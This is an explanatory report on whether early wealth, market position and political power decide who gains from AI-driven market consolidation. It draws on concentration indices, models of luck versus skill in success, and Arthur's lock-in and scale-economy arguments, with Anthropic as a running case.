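# Does early economic and political power decide who gains from AI-driven market consolidation?

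## The question and the terms it uses

Market consolidation happens when fewer firms come to hold a larger share of a market or a whole economy. Many writers on artificial intelligence expect AI to cause it quickly, and expect those who are rich, well connected or technically ahead at that time to stay on top afterwards. Others expect such a large change to produce new winners, as rivals copy the leading firms and old fortunes lose their value. Early accumulation is wealth, market position or political influence gained before advanced AI comes into wide use, and the two groups disagree about how much of that advantage will last.

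Advanced AI means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Full automation is a stronger condition, in which AI and robots can do all work, so human labour no longer limits production. The difference matters because as long as some necessary job still needs a person, people who can do that job can sell their labour.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an early version of the expectation in *Machine intelligence and capital*, where he thought there was a good chance that the distribution of resources shortly after human-level AI arrives would have very long-lasting consequences. The popular version is the idea of a "permanent underclass". Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* describes widespread worry in the San Francisco Bay Area that AI will make a stratified economic order permanent, and adds that the worry depends on a fairly specific set of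 premises. *Against the permanent underclass*, a forum post, describes the whole discussion as faintly farcical, but reports that it has driven acquaintances of the writer to try frantically to earn money while they still can.

### Four ways of being ahead

People tend to conflate wealth, market share, a lead in capability and political power when they discuss who is "ahead". These often occur together, but each also occurs without the others.

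Large American university endowments are an example of wealth held without an AI model, a dominant product or a seat in government. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell repeats Thomas Piketty's finding that the largest of these endowments earned outsized returns between 1980 and 2010, and that the bigger an endowment was at the start, the higher its return.

Market share can come without a technical lead. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time; an open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. The economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Chinese open-weight models drew about 66 percent of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a platform that passes users' requests to many different models. The most capable models at the time were American. (OpenRouter is a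 single platform, and its users may care more about price than most.)

In AI, a lead is how many months earlier one developer reaches a given level of capability than another. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is among the leading developers. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated it a national security supply chain risk, after the company refused to let the military use its products for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and that an appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one.

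The same episode shows political power on its own. The Defense Secretary has no AI company or customers, yet could shut one of the world's best AI developers out of military contracts. That power had limits. In August a federal judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation under a different law, and Anthropic has since asked the appeals court to reconsider, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports.

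Most of the argument about early accumulation is about how easily one kind of advantage leads to another: how far money can buy a lead, how much a lead helps attract customers, and how much influence over the state customers or money bring.

### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the market share of the largest firm, or the combined share of the largest three or four. That leaves out how the rest of the market is divided, so competition authorities mostly use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share.

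If four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, the squares of their shares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, and the index is their sum, 3,000. If two firms hold 90 and 10 percent, the squares are 8,100 and 100, and the index is 8,200. The index reaches its maximum of 10,000 when one firm has the whole market, and it is 100 when a hundred firms have 1 percent each.

Squaring gives large firms extra weight. In the four-firm market, the leader makes 40 percent of the sales but accounts for more than half of the index. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, an interpretation Akimitsu credits to the economist Morris Adelman. The four-firm market is as concentrated as one with 3.3 equal firms, and the two-firm market is as concentrated as one with 1.2.

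American authorities generally regard a market with an index between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*. Both invented markets are well above 1,800. Authorities also use the index to judge mergers. If the firms with 20 and 10 percent combine, a square of 900 replaces squares of 400 and 100, and the index rises by 400. Under the merger guidelines, the authorities presume that a merger harms competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points in a highly concentrated market, according to the Department's *Guideline 1*.

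The hard part of calculating the index is choosing what to count. For AI models in 2026, Akimitsu gets about 1,150 from usage on OpenRouter, while *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) gets 2,086 from its own estimates of market share. That paper calls its figure "moderately concentrated", which would have been correct under the threshold of 2,500 that American authorities set in 2010, but not since they lowered it in 2023. When Akimitsu counts frontier models by the developer's country, the index exceeds 5,500 because nearly all come from the United States or China.

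A high score does not prove market power either. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's caution that concentration can rise because efficient firms are winning customers, and that telling this apart from weak competition requires a close look at the particular market.

A more serious gap is that the index doesn't show whether the same firm stays ahead. It would be 3,000 every year in a market where one firm kept a 40 percent share for twenty years, and also in a market where a different firm held that share each year. Early position decided who stayed ahead only in the first market. Economists call a market contestable when newcomers have a real chance of displacing the leader, and a concentrated market can also be contestable.

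### The layers of the AI industry

"The AI market" is several markets arranged in layers. Chip firms design and make the processors. Cloud companies put those processors in data centres and rent out computing. Model developers use the computing to train and run models, and application firms build products on the models, from chatbots to coding tools. *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, by Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, counts training data as a separate layer. A firm is upstream of another if it supplies something the other needs. The layers are a simplification, since many firms work in several at once. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces links among roughly 9,700 organisations and describes the result as more a network with loops than a chain.

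Concentration differs greatly between layers. On Akimitsu's figures, cloud computing scores 1,410, not far above models. Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into a working AI chip, scores 8,100 because the Taiwanese firm TSMC does about 90 percent of it. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, so that step scores the maximum of 10,000.

The reason is what a newcomer must do to offer a substitute. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) lists the obstacles in chips: high fixed costs, long development times, skills that firms acquire only by making chips, and software that ties customers to their existing supplier. Training a frontier model is also expensive, and the OECD still calls the model market highly oligopolistic. But open-weight models lower the cost of entry and put pressure on prices, and the developer offering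 the best performance for its price tends to keep that position for only a few months. In applications, a start-up can enter cheaply, but one product can still come to dominate the market if it grows more useful as more people use it or comes preinstalled on phones.

A concentrated layer can also have power over a contested one. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) models a company that controls the computing used to run AI and also sells its own applications. Such a company may profit from giving rival applications worse terms of access, even if it never sells below cost to drive them out. The model assumes one dominant supplier, but in April 2026 the real market had three large suppliers selling to businesses.

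Sometimes a supplier's power lies in refusing to sell. Akimitsu points out that a rise in an input's price raises a product's cost in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If a metal makes up 1 percent of the cost of a chip, doubling the metal's price adds about 1 percent, but if nobody will sell the metal, the chip can't be made.

It is therefore unclear which layer will end up with the profits, and someone who correctly predicts that AI will concentrate wealth could still be wrong about who gets it. Maximilian Gahntz's *Who Wins AI?* (2026) sorts possible futures by how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build one. Today's leading developers earn enough to justify their valuations only if models stay distinct and expensive to build. Suppliers of chips and computing do well in all four of his scenarios.

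### The chain of claims

The expectation that AI will consolidate markets quickly, in favour of those already ahead, is made up of several claims.

The argument that early power decides who gains often assumes that today's leading firms and richest people succeeded by being better, and so will keep winning. If they succeeded through luck or timing, their record is weak evidence about who will gain from AI-driven consolidation.

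Another claim is that a lead grows over time. Economists use "increasing returns" for cases where being larger or more widely used makes a firm or product more competitive, and "first-mover advantage" for the lasting benefit of entering a market early. AI may add a feedback loop, in which a developer whose AI can do AI research gets better AI sooner, uses it to speed up the research, and pulls away from its rivals. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, takes this possibility seriously but allows that the loop might fade and let competitors catch up. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) goes further and argues that the expectation that one winner would take the whole market has already proved wrong for AI models. *AI and the Economy* (2026) observes that new technology has long lowered barriers to entry while also rewarding scale, and that AI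 does both. Theory alone therefore cannot settle whether a lead will grow.

A further claim is that market position leads to political power. Akimitsu cites Luigi Zingales for the idea of another loop, in which market power gives a firm the means and motive to seek political influence, and that influence protects its market power. Anthropic's trouble with the Pentagon shows that a strong market position does not guarantee a friendly government.

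Next, dominance has to spread from AI to the rest of the economy. The August 2026 dispute over whether Anthropic could become the "only private company" was about this prospect. No company is close to that today, and 80,000 Hours estimates that none earns even 1 percent of world GDP. AI firms could also do very well and still pass most of the gains to their customers, if competition keeps prices low.

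The last claim is that the wealthy keep their position through full automation. Capital is everything productive other than labour, such as machines, data centres and software, and the money that buys it. The capital share is the part of total income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers. Whether it rises as machines multiply depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily capital can replace labour. If capital earns a third of all income and the amount of capital per worker doubles, an elasticity of 2 raises capital's share to about 41 percent, because the new machines can take over work that people did. An elasticity of 0.5 lowers it to 20 percent, because machines are now plentiful and the workers they need are scarce. With an elasticity of 1, it stays at a third.

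People who accept this last claim disagree about what follows from it. Rudolf Laine's essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI that replaces labour further entrenches existing powers. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a common name for roughly what this report calls advanced AI.) Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises a version in which the distribution of wealth freezes, because nobody can rise by working and everyone has equally good AI investment advice, so every fortune grows at the same rate. Trammell and Patel instead expect the gaps to keep widening, in favour of the heirs of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors.

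Each of these claims can fail while the others hold. A firm's lead can grow even if the firm got ahead by luck. Existing fortunes can survive full automation even if no AI company becomes dominant, provided their owners have a small stake in every company. But the full story, in which today's AI leaders end up running the economy and their owners stay rich for good, requires nearly all of the claims to be true. Someone who gave each of the five claims an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would have to give all five together about a 33 percent chance.

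### Slow and rapid consolidation

Market consolidation can take decades or a few years, and those who worry about AI are concerned with the faster kind. As evidence of the slower kind, Akimitsu cites estimates that the average markup of American firms (the amount by which price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit) rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent over roughly four decades, and that more than three quarters of American industries became more concentrated after the late 1990s. Other economists dispute this trend, finding that concentration in narrowly defined product markets typically fell between 1994 and 2019.

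Speed matters because the institutions that respond to consolidation have their own schedules. Americans elect a president ten times in forty years, but a consolidation that takes three years could begin and end between two elections. 80,000 Hours similarly says that very fast progress could leave election cycles too slow to have much influence. Courts are slow too. Anthropic waited six months for an appeals court to rule on a single designation. The OECD says that regulators may hamper innovation if they act early, but that if they act late, the concentration may have become entrenched and hard to undo.

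Rivals also face physical delays. Akimitsu reports that a typical new power plant in the United States waits about five years for a grid connection, and that a new transmission line can take four to eight years to build. A competitor that needs new power for its data centres may not get it before a rapid consolidation is over. But the same queue holds back a leader that wants to expand, and fast-moving markets are risky for leaders too. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* estimates that OpenAI's share of the language-model market fell from 65 to 34 percent in the three years to early 2026.

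## Whether commercial success is evidence of merit

People who expect today's AI leaders to stay ahead often think they got ahead by being better. "Better" can mean that a company sells a better product, that its people are more skilled, or that they deserve their position and are fit to hold power. Any one of these can easily be true without the others, and evidence for one is not evidence for another.

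A company can have the best coding model because it had more computing power than its rivals, or because one of several research ideas happened to work. A more skilled team with a tenth of the money might have a worse model. Revenue doesn't even prove that the product is better, since people also buy what came with their phone or what their colleagues use. Skill at training models also doesn't imply good judgement about who should control them.

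In *Equality, Value, and Merit*, a chapter of *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), the economist Friedrich Hayek separated the value of what people do for others from their merit in doing it. Although he was a famous defender of free markets, he called the argument that markets reward the deserving indefensible.

For Hayek, value is what other people get out of a result. Merit is what makes conduct praiseworthy, and it depends on effort and sacrifice, given what the person knew and could do. An accidental invention can be very valuable to others and involve little merit, while a conscientious attempt that fails completely can have a lot. Talent doesn't count as merit either, because nobody can take credit for a naturally fine voice. Hayek also mentions a pianist who reportedly said he would perform even if he had to pay to do it. The audience gets the same music whether or not playing it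 is a sacrifice for him.

Hayek thought markets were right to pay for value rather than merit. Buyers can judge what a result is worth to them, but to judge merit they would have to know what the seller knew, how hard the seller tried and which circumstances the seller controlled. Merit is hardest to judge in research and speculation, where nobody can tell beforehand who will succeed and many of those who fail "may have striven as meritoriously" as the winners. Frontier AI development is both. Someone could therefore accept Hayek's whole case for letting AI founders keep their fortunes and still deny that the fortunes show the founders deserve them.

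Most people use the word "merit" more broadly, to include skill. In that sense, commercial success could be evidence of merit, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much of the success was due to luck.

### Estimating skill from results

Suppose a company's result is the sum of its skill and its luck, which are unrelated and follow bell curves with the same variance (a measure of how widely values spread around their average). If the company's result is four units above average, the best estimate is that skill and luck each contributed two of those units, because they vary equally.

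With unequal variances, the estimate is:

expected skill above average = result above average × variance of skill ÷ (variance of skill + variance of luck)

A result of four implies an expected skill of three if skill varies three times as much as luck, but an expected skill of only one if luck varies three times as much as skill.

These are averages, and a single company can differ greatly from them. If skill and luck each have a standard deviation of two units (the standard deviation is the square root of the variance), the company with the result of four has about an 8 percent chance of being less skilled than average, so it is still probably better than most. But if its luck next time is independent of its luck this time, its next result should be about two units above average, half its current advantage.

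Nobody knows the two variances for AI companies, but there are reasons to think luck matters more near the top than elsewhere. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a 1977 model by the organisation theorist James March in which an organisation repeatedly promotes its best people. Each round removes the least skilled, so those who remain are very good but also very similar in skill, and chance accounts for more of the remaining differences between them. March found a similar pattern in the careers of Wisconsin school superintendents, whose chances of promotion or dismissal did not vary noticeably from person to person.

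In March's 1991 model of competition among firms, as the number of competitors grows, the overall winner is increasingly likely to be the firm with the most variable results, even if its average is poor. A cautious firm rarely does badly, but it also rarely does well enough to beat a thousand others. If AI development works like this, a founder who committed everything to one idea and won may have had worse judgement than rivals who divided their resources among several and lost.

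### How small differences become large revenues

Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that the top 0.5 percent of companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator account for more than two thirds of the group's total market value. Some readers will think a gap this large is too large for luck to explain, since it seems to require an equally large difference in ability.

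Commercial success doesn't show how much better a product is if revenue depends on rank. Imagine two AI models that cost the same, one of which completes 91 percent of a customer's tasks and the other 90 percent. If every customer buys the better one, its maker gets all the revenue, even though the products are nearly identical. Economists call this a superstar effect, or a winner-take-all market.

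Luck makes revenue an even less reliable sign of skill. Suppose customers compare the two models in a single trial, and each model's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of three points. The weaker model then wins about 41 percent of the time, and its maker gets all the revenue. An observer who saw only the revenues would conclude that that company was far better.

This is hard to check in a real market because its history happens only once. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) got around the problem by running the same market several times. The study recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and let them listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were randomly divided among eight "worlds" and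 also saw how often earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

The researchers measured a song's quality by its popularity in the group that chose without seeing the counts. Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in that group, and the hits varied from world to world. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs' shares of downloads were the hardest to predict.

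Salganik and his co-authors ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in a grid in random order and then in a single column with the most downloaded at the top. The column made downloads more unequal and less predictable. People inside any one world would have seen wide agreement about which songs were good, and the winner would have seemed obvious.

How much of this carries over to AI is debatable. Music is a matter of taste, and the songs cost nothing. A bank choosing an AI model can test several on its own work before paying, which should make quality count for more. On the other hand, Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets than in their experiment, because real markets also have advertising and media attention. A person who picks a chatbot because friends use it is in much the same position as the teenagers. (Random early events can also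 fix market shares for years, through mechanisms that a one-off download doesn't involve.)

### When the top performer isn't the most skilled

In the bell-curve calculation, a better result always means higher expected skill, even if the increase is smaller than it looks. Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in 2012 that among top performers, a better result may not mean higher expected skill. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains their paper in plain terms.

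Denrell and Liu simulated agents, most of them with skill close to average, over a long series of trials. In one model, each success made the next success more likely, and each failure made it less likely. The number of successes was a good guide to skill when this reinforcement was weak, but when it was strong, the agents with the most successes were on average less skilled than agents who had done fairly well. Highly skilled agents were rare and had little room to improve on an already excellent record, while moderately skilled agents were so common that the lucky ones made up much of the top group. In the other model, random noise in performance had a similar effect.

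Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 10 brilliant companies and 1,000 competent ones. Eight of the brilliant companies become solid successes and 2 become enormous ones. Of the competent companies, 50 become solid successes and 30 become enormous ones through lucky timing. A brilliant company is then 16 times as likely as a competent one to become a solid success, but only about 7 times as likely to become an enormous one. About 14 percent of the solid successes are brilliant (8 of 58), compared with about 6 percent of the enormous ones (2 of 32), so someone looking for a brilliant company should prefer the solid successes.

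Some evidence of this comes from outside simulations. Liu and Tsay describe an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American Billboard charts from 1980 to 2008. For acts that reached the top 20, the next single was expected to peak at about 40th to 45th place on average. Acts that peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best predicted follow-up. The test is indirect because a follow-up single measures later success, not talent.

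Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared Swedish men's later earnings with a direct measure of one ability, their scores on cognitive tests taken during compulsory military service. Average scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off and dipped slightly among the very highest earners. The top earners still scored well above average, but the study found no sign that men with very high salaries had higher cognitive ability than men who earned half as much. As Oikofuge points out, the test leaves out motivation, social skill and creativity, any of which might explain high pay.

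None of this means the biggest AI company is likely to be worse than the second biggest. Denrell and Liu's result depends on whether skill alone could have produced the outcome. A skilled team can deliberately build a model that solves difficult problems reliably. Becoming the fastest-growing company of the decade probably takes several lucky breaks as well as skill, so it is weaker evidence of skill than building such a model.

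### How long a firm must excel

A long record of success should be more convincing evidence of merit than a short one. In *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012) compared American companies' records from 1965 to 2008 with what a random process would produce. More companies sustained high performance than chance predicted, so chance alone did not account for all of them. But chance also produced enough long winning runs to fool many observers.

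*Where have you gone Joe DiMaggio*, an earlier Ivey Business Journal article by the same researchers, describes the method in detail, using data from 1966 to 2006. The researchers ranked companies each year by return on assets (profit divided by the value of everything the company owns), adjusted for industry, size and other factors, and sorted them into tenths. They then counted how often companies moved from each tenth to every other. A company in the top tenth had a 49 percent chance of staying there the next year. Finally, they simulated the history of each of more than 17,000 companies 1,000 times, moving it between tenths at random according to those probabilities.

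Under those odds, a company that starts in the top tenth has about a 1 in 600 chance of staying there for nine more years. If only one company with 10 years of data were examined, 4 years in the top tenth would suggest more than luck, with 90 percent confidence. But there were so many 10-year companies that more than half of those with such a record could be false positives. To get the risk of a false positive below 10 percent, the researchers had to require all 10 years in the top tenth. A company with 41 years of data needed at least 15 years in the top tenth, and the drug maker Merck had 22.

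They then applied the test to companies that popular business books had held up as models of success. Of the 228 companies named in eleven such books, the researchers could classify 150, and 30 of those passed. None of the 8 they classified from *Good to Great*, one of the best-known books of this type, passed.

A company that fails this test may still be excellent. The random process already includes a strong tendency to stay near the top, and some of that tendency could come from skill. The researchers conclude that nobody can confidently rule out luck for the companies that fail. A young AI company can't yet pass, however good it is. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so it can't have ten years of top results before the 2030s.

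### Why success looks deserved

Although success is uncertain evidence of merit, people readily rely on it, and sometimes they are right to. Liu and Tsay note that copying successful people is one of the oldest human habits, and it works whenever the successful are better on average, even if they are also luckier. But experiments on fairness suggest that people treat success as earned even when they know it came mostly from luck.

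Cappelen, Moene and colleagues (2017), in *The merit primacy effect*, hired pairs of online workers and gave one worker in each pair the whole payment of $6. They then asked 1,005 other people, the "spectators", whether to move some of the money to the worker who had nothing. They told some spectators that a lottery had decided the payment, and others that performance on a task had. For two further groups, performance decided either 10 or 90 percent of the money and the lottery decided the rest.

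| Part of the payment that performance decided | Spectators who split the money equally | Spectators who let the winner keep everything |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 10% |
| 10 percent | 22% | 16% |
| 90 percent | 18% | 27% |
| All | 28% | 23% |

In the 10 percent row, winners owed $5.40 of their $6 to a lottery, yet spectators treated them almost as if they had earned all of it. If spectators had weighted luck and performance by how much of the money each determined, their decisions would have been far closer to those in the first row. Cappelen and colleagues calculate that spectators gave these winners almost 20 percent more than that rule implied. Although nobody had misled them about the lottery, spectators treated a small amount of merit as enough to justify a reward that came mostly from luck.

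Success also depends on circumstances that shape how hard people try. In experiments with about 9,000 Americans, Andre (2023), in *Shallow Meritocracy*, asked participants to divide earnings between two workers. One worker was randomly assigned a rate of 50 cents per task and the other 10 cents. In one condition, neither worker knew their rate while working, so both had the same incentive. In the other, they knew their rates, and workers completed roughly three times as many tasks at the high rate. Participants rewarded effort to the same extent in both conditions, giving workers on the low rate no meaningful compensation for their weaker incentive.

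Participants knew that the rates affected effort, and when Andre asked how strongly, they slightly overestimated the effect. But they couldn't know what this particular worker would have done at the higher rate, and that kept many of them from compensating the disadvantaged worker. When Andre told them, many did, though others would not have done so in any case. Andre estimates that 40 percent of participants think people should be paid for what they actually did, whatever the circumstances, and that 28 percent think pay should reflect what people would have done in comparable circumstances.

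The same difficulty is severe with AI companies. Observers who judge by what they can see will give the credit to a richer company with vast computing power, because nobody can know what a poorer rival would have built with the same machines.

In a large American survey experiment, Fehr and Vollmann (2022) found that receiving economic rewards led people to believe more strongly that success depends on effort rather than luck. Successful people also preferred not to learn the true reasons for their success. These experiments involve small payments and judgements about fairness, so they don't show how investors or voters judge AI founders, but they do give a reason to discount the founders' own accounts of why they won.

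### Reading merit into AI revenues

Revenue can be evidence of power without being evidence of merit. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity*, a forum post about the "only private company" dispute, treats the growth of Anthropic's annualised revenue from $9 billion to $47 billion in five months as an early sign of unprecedented speed in acquiring power. That inference doesn't depend on Anthropic being skilled or good, since a company that grew by luck would have the same money. The post also discusses how rivals and governments might combine against the company.

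Commercial success is hard to interpret as evidence that Anthropic's safety strategy is sound, because the strategy requires it. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) describes the company's founding argument that powerful AI will arrive whether or not safety-minded developers build it, so they should be at the frontier, where they can attract researchers, influence policy and set an example for rivals to copy. Anthropic calls the last part a "race to the top". This argument implies that Anthropic would have failed if it were commercially weak, but commercial strength alone doesn't show that the strategy has worked.

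Dubach rejects the inference from commercial success to merit, writing that "Anthropic-the-company and Anthropic-the-thesis are different things to evaluate". OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt safety frameworks that resemble Anthropic's, but pressure from regulators could have led all three in that direction. Commercial success may even work against the strategy, since rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic once they are competing with it for contracts. Dubach proposes a test that bears on the strategy more directly than sales do, which is whether safety practices spread between developers faster than new capabilities. In May 2026 he thought capabilities were spreading faster.

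Dubach's profile also contains better evidence of quality and skill than total revenue. Large companies in regulated industries chose Anthropic after comparing it with competitors, which suggests that its product was good for their purposes. Anthropic also claims internally to earn 2.1 times as much revenue per dollar of computing as its largest rival. Dubach can't verify the number, but it is the right kind of number, because it removes the advantage of simply owning more computers. (It doesn't remove luck. A company might have happened to focus early on the customers who turned out to pay most.)

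Valuations are weaker evidence than either, because they reflect what investors expect. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and at $380 billion in February 2026. The company's products improved in those months, but the skill of its people and the soundness of its safety strategy are unlikely to have doubled.

Evidence about character has to come from something other than commercial success. In November 2023 OpenAI's board offered Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the top job at OpenAI or a merger of the two companies, and he declined both. Dubach reads this as the signal of sincerity that required the greatest sacrifice Amodei could have made. It is better evidence of motive than any amount of revenue, because he had to give something up, though a sincere person can still have a bad plan. Amodei has also been frank about the limits of his foresight. Asked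 in 2024 about the timeline for scaling, the practice of improving AI by training larger models on more data, he claimed to have invented it and then added: "I don't know that much about that either. I can't predict it." Hayek would not have found this strange, because people can contribute something of enormous value without knowing where it will lead.

### Repeated success against strong rivals

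The leading AI developers can reply that they have built strong models generation after generation, against rivals with billions of dollars to spend. Money alone doesn't buy such a record. Blue Origin had one of the world's richest owners and still fell far behind SpaceX.

The earlier calculation supports this reply. If luck is independent in each generation, it increasingly averages out. A developer whose results average four units above the norm has expected skill of 2 units after one generation, about 2.7 after two, 3.3 after five and 3.6 after ten. A long winning run is also stronger evidence of skill when there are few competitors. Among thousands of companies, a few will have long winning runs by chance, but if five equally good developers compete and chance picks the winner each time, the probability that any one of them wins five times in a row is 1 in 625.

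The lead in value for money changes hands often, but the same small group of companies stays near the top. This is good evidence that those companies are more skilled than the many that never got close. It is much weaker evidence about which of them is best, since they may all be very good and nearly equal, as in March's model of promotion.

Luck also carries over between generations, because an early success brings money, which buys computing power and researchers for the next attempt. If half of the variance in luck is permanent and the other half changes with each generation, the developer's expected skill never rises above about 2.7, however many generations it averages four units above the norm. More rounds of competition can even make survival a worse sign of skill. *When More Selection is Worse*, by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, describes a simple model in which the average skill of survivors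 first rises and eventually falls as selection continues.

Investors may choose sensibly and still turn a developer's early luck into a lasting advantage. Drugov, Meyer and Möller (2026), in *Selecting the Best*, analyse an organisation that tries to pick the abler of two competitors from rough measures of performance. They show that even the best possible selection process favours whoever did well early, so early luck persists. If investors likewise back the developer with the better early results, the present leaders could go on winning without any special merit.

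Repeated commercial success leaves most questions about safety and power open. Customers pay for what a model does now, and a strategy with a small risk of disaster looks fine until the disaster happens. A company whose approach had a 5 percent chance of catastrophe each year would still have about a 77 percent chance of getting through five years without one, perhaps with record revenue every year. Sales are also no evidence about whether a company has a better claim to lead than an elected government or a court, because a business that buys a coding assistant is only comparing it with other coding assistants.

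## How an early lead in AI can grow or shrink

A company that got ahead by luck can stay ahead if its lead helps it improve faster than its rivals. The best-known account of how this can happen is the economist Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

### Arthur's model of lock-in

In Arthur's model, people arrive one at a time, in random order, and choose permanently between two technologies, A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it.

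Suppose that people who prefer technology A value it at 10 and technology B at 8, that people who prefer B have the opposite values, and that each earlier adopter adds 0.1 to a technology's value. At first everyone picks their favourite. But if B happens to get more than 20 adopters ahead, its lead adds more than 2 points to its value, so even people who prefer A choose B. From then on everyone chooses B, which Arthur calls lock-in.

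The gap between the two totals moves up or down by one with equal probability at each arrival, so it must eventually reach the point of lock-in on one side or the other. With these numbers, that takes about 440 adopters on average. The worse technology can win. If B wins, A might have improved much more with wide use, but nobody finds out because no single person gains by going back to A.

An urn containing one red ball and one blue ball illustrates the role of early luck. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, adds another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first ball is red, the urn now holds two red balls and one blue, so the next ball has a two-thirds chance of being red. The chance that the first three draws are all red is 1 in 4. If they are, 80 percent of the balls are then red, and red has about a 94 percent chance of ending up in the majority.

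The first draw moves red's share by 17 percentage points, but the hundredth moves it by less than one. The share therefore settles down, and where it settles depends mostly on the early draws. Before the first draw, every final share is equally likely.

In this urn, the chance of drawing a colour equals its share of the balls, and both colours usually survive. Arthur and the mathematicians Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski also studied urns where the chance and the share differ. If a colour with 60 percent of the balls is drawn 69 percent of the time, and larger shares get a similar boost, one colour ends up with almost all the balls. If a colour with 60 percent is drawn only 55 percent of the time, its share drifts back towards half. An early lead in AI could behave in any of these ways, depending on how strongly a developer's present position affects its future growth.

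Lock-in also requires conditions that may not hold for AI. If adopters after the fifteenth add no value in the earlier example, popularity adds at most 1.5 points, too little to overcome a preference worth 2, and both technologies survive. Lock-in is much weaker if people can switch easily. A newcomer can break it with a product good enough to outweigh the leader's accumulated advantage, and AI developers release new models every few months. Finally, nobody owns the technologies in Arthur's basic model, but in a real market, a rich company that has fallen behind can pay people to adopt its product.

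### Fixed costs and revenue

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, ask whether the market for AI models will become concentrated, as many markets for digital platforms of the early 2000s did. Those markets began with a first mover, attracted many rivals that lost money for years, and ended with one or a few survivors earning monopoly profits. Korinek and Vipra attribute this to economies of scale, network effects, user data and user inertia. They find some of these forces in AI too, but network effects are much weaker because a ChatGPT user gains little directly when somebody else joins.

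Economies of scale are the clearest similarity. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, while running it costs a little more for each user. The average cost per user is

average cost = F/q + c

where F is the cost of training, q is the number of users and c is the cost of serving one of them. Suppose F is $1 billion and c is $20 a year. With 10 million users, the average cost in the first year is $120. With 100 million it is $30, and with a billion it is $21. At a price of $40, the company with 100 million users makes a profit, and the company with 10 million loses $80 on each of them.

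This loop weakens as companies grow. Going from 10 million users to 100 million saves $90 per user, but going from 100 million to a billion saves only $9. Scale therefore protects large companies from small ones much better than it protects the largest company from the second largest.

Training costs have been rising, however. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for frontier systems had been growing about threefold a year. As training costs rise, a market of a given size can support fewer developers, which pushes it towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. But the market is growing too. Suppose training a frontier model costs $10 billion, and customers pay all developers together $100 billion a year more than it costs to serve them. That is enough to pay for ten developers. If training costs triple each year and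 the $100 billion only doubles, the market can support two developers after three years. If the $100 billion quadruples each year, it can support 23. Korinek and Vipra think it unclear whether training costs or the market will grow faster.

Large revenues can pay for the computing power that produces the next model, which then brings in more revenue. Todd calls this a flywheel in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, but his figures show that it hasn't protected the first mover's lead. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year, while Anthropic's had been growing tenfold. At those rates, if Anthropic started with a third of OpenAI's revenue, it would catch up in about a year.

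The revenue loop fails if developers have no money left after serving their customers. In late 2024, Korinek and Vipra observed that similar models and fierce price competition had pushed prices down until they barely covered the cost of running the models. The loop also matters less if investors will pay for a follower's computing before it has customers. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its model ranked third on a leaderboard that Korinek and Vipra use. They take this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could contest the market. Only the very rich and those they back can spend that much, so people with early wealth can still benefit when early leaders in AI lose ground.

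### Data, talent and switching costs

User data could produce another feedback loop. People's questions, corrections and complaints help a developer improve its model, and the better model attracts more users. Korinek and Vipra consider this loop real but say that user data is not the main source of improvement.

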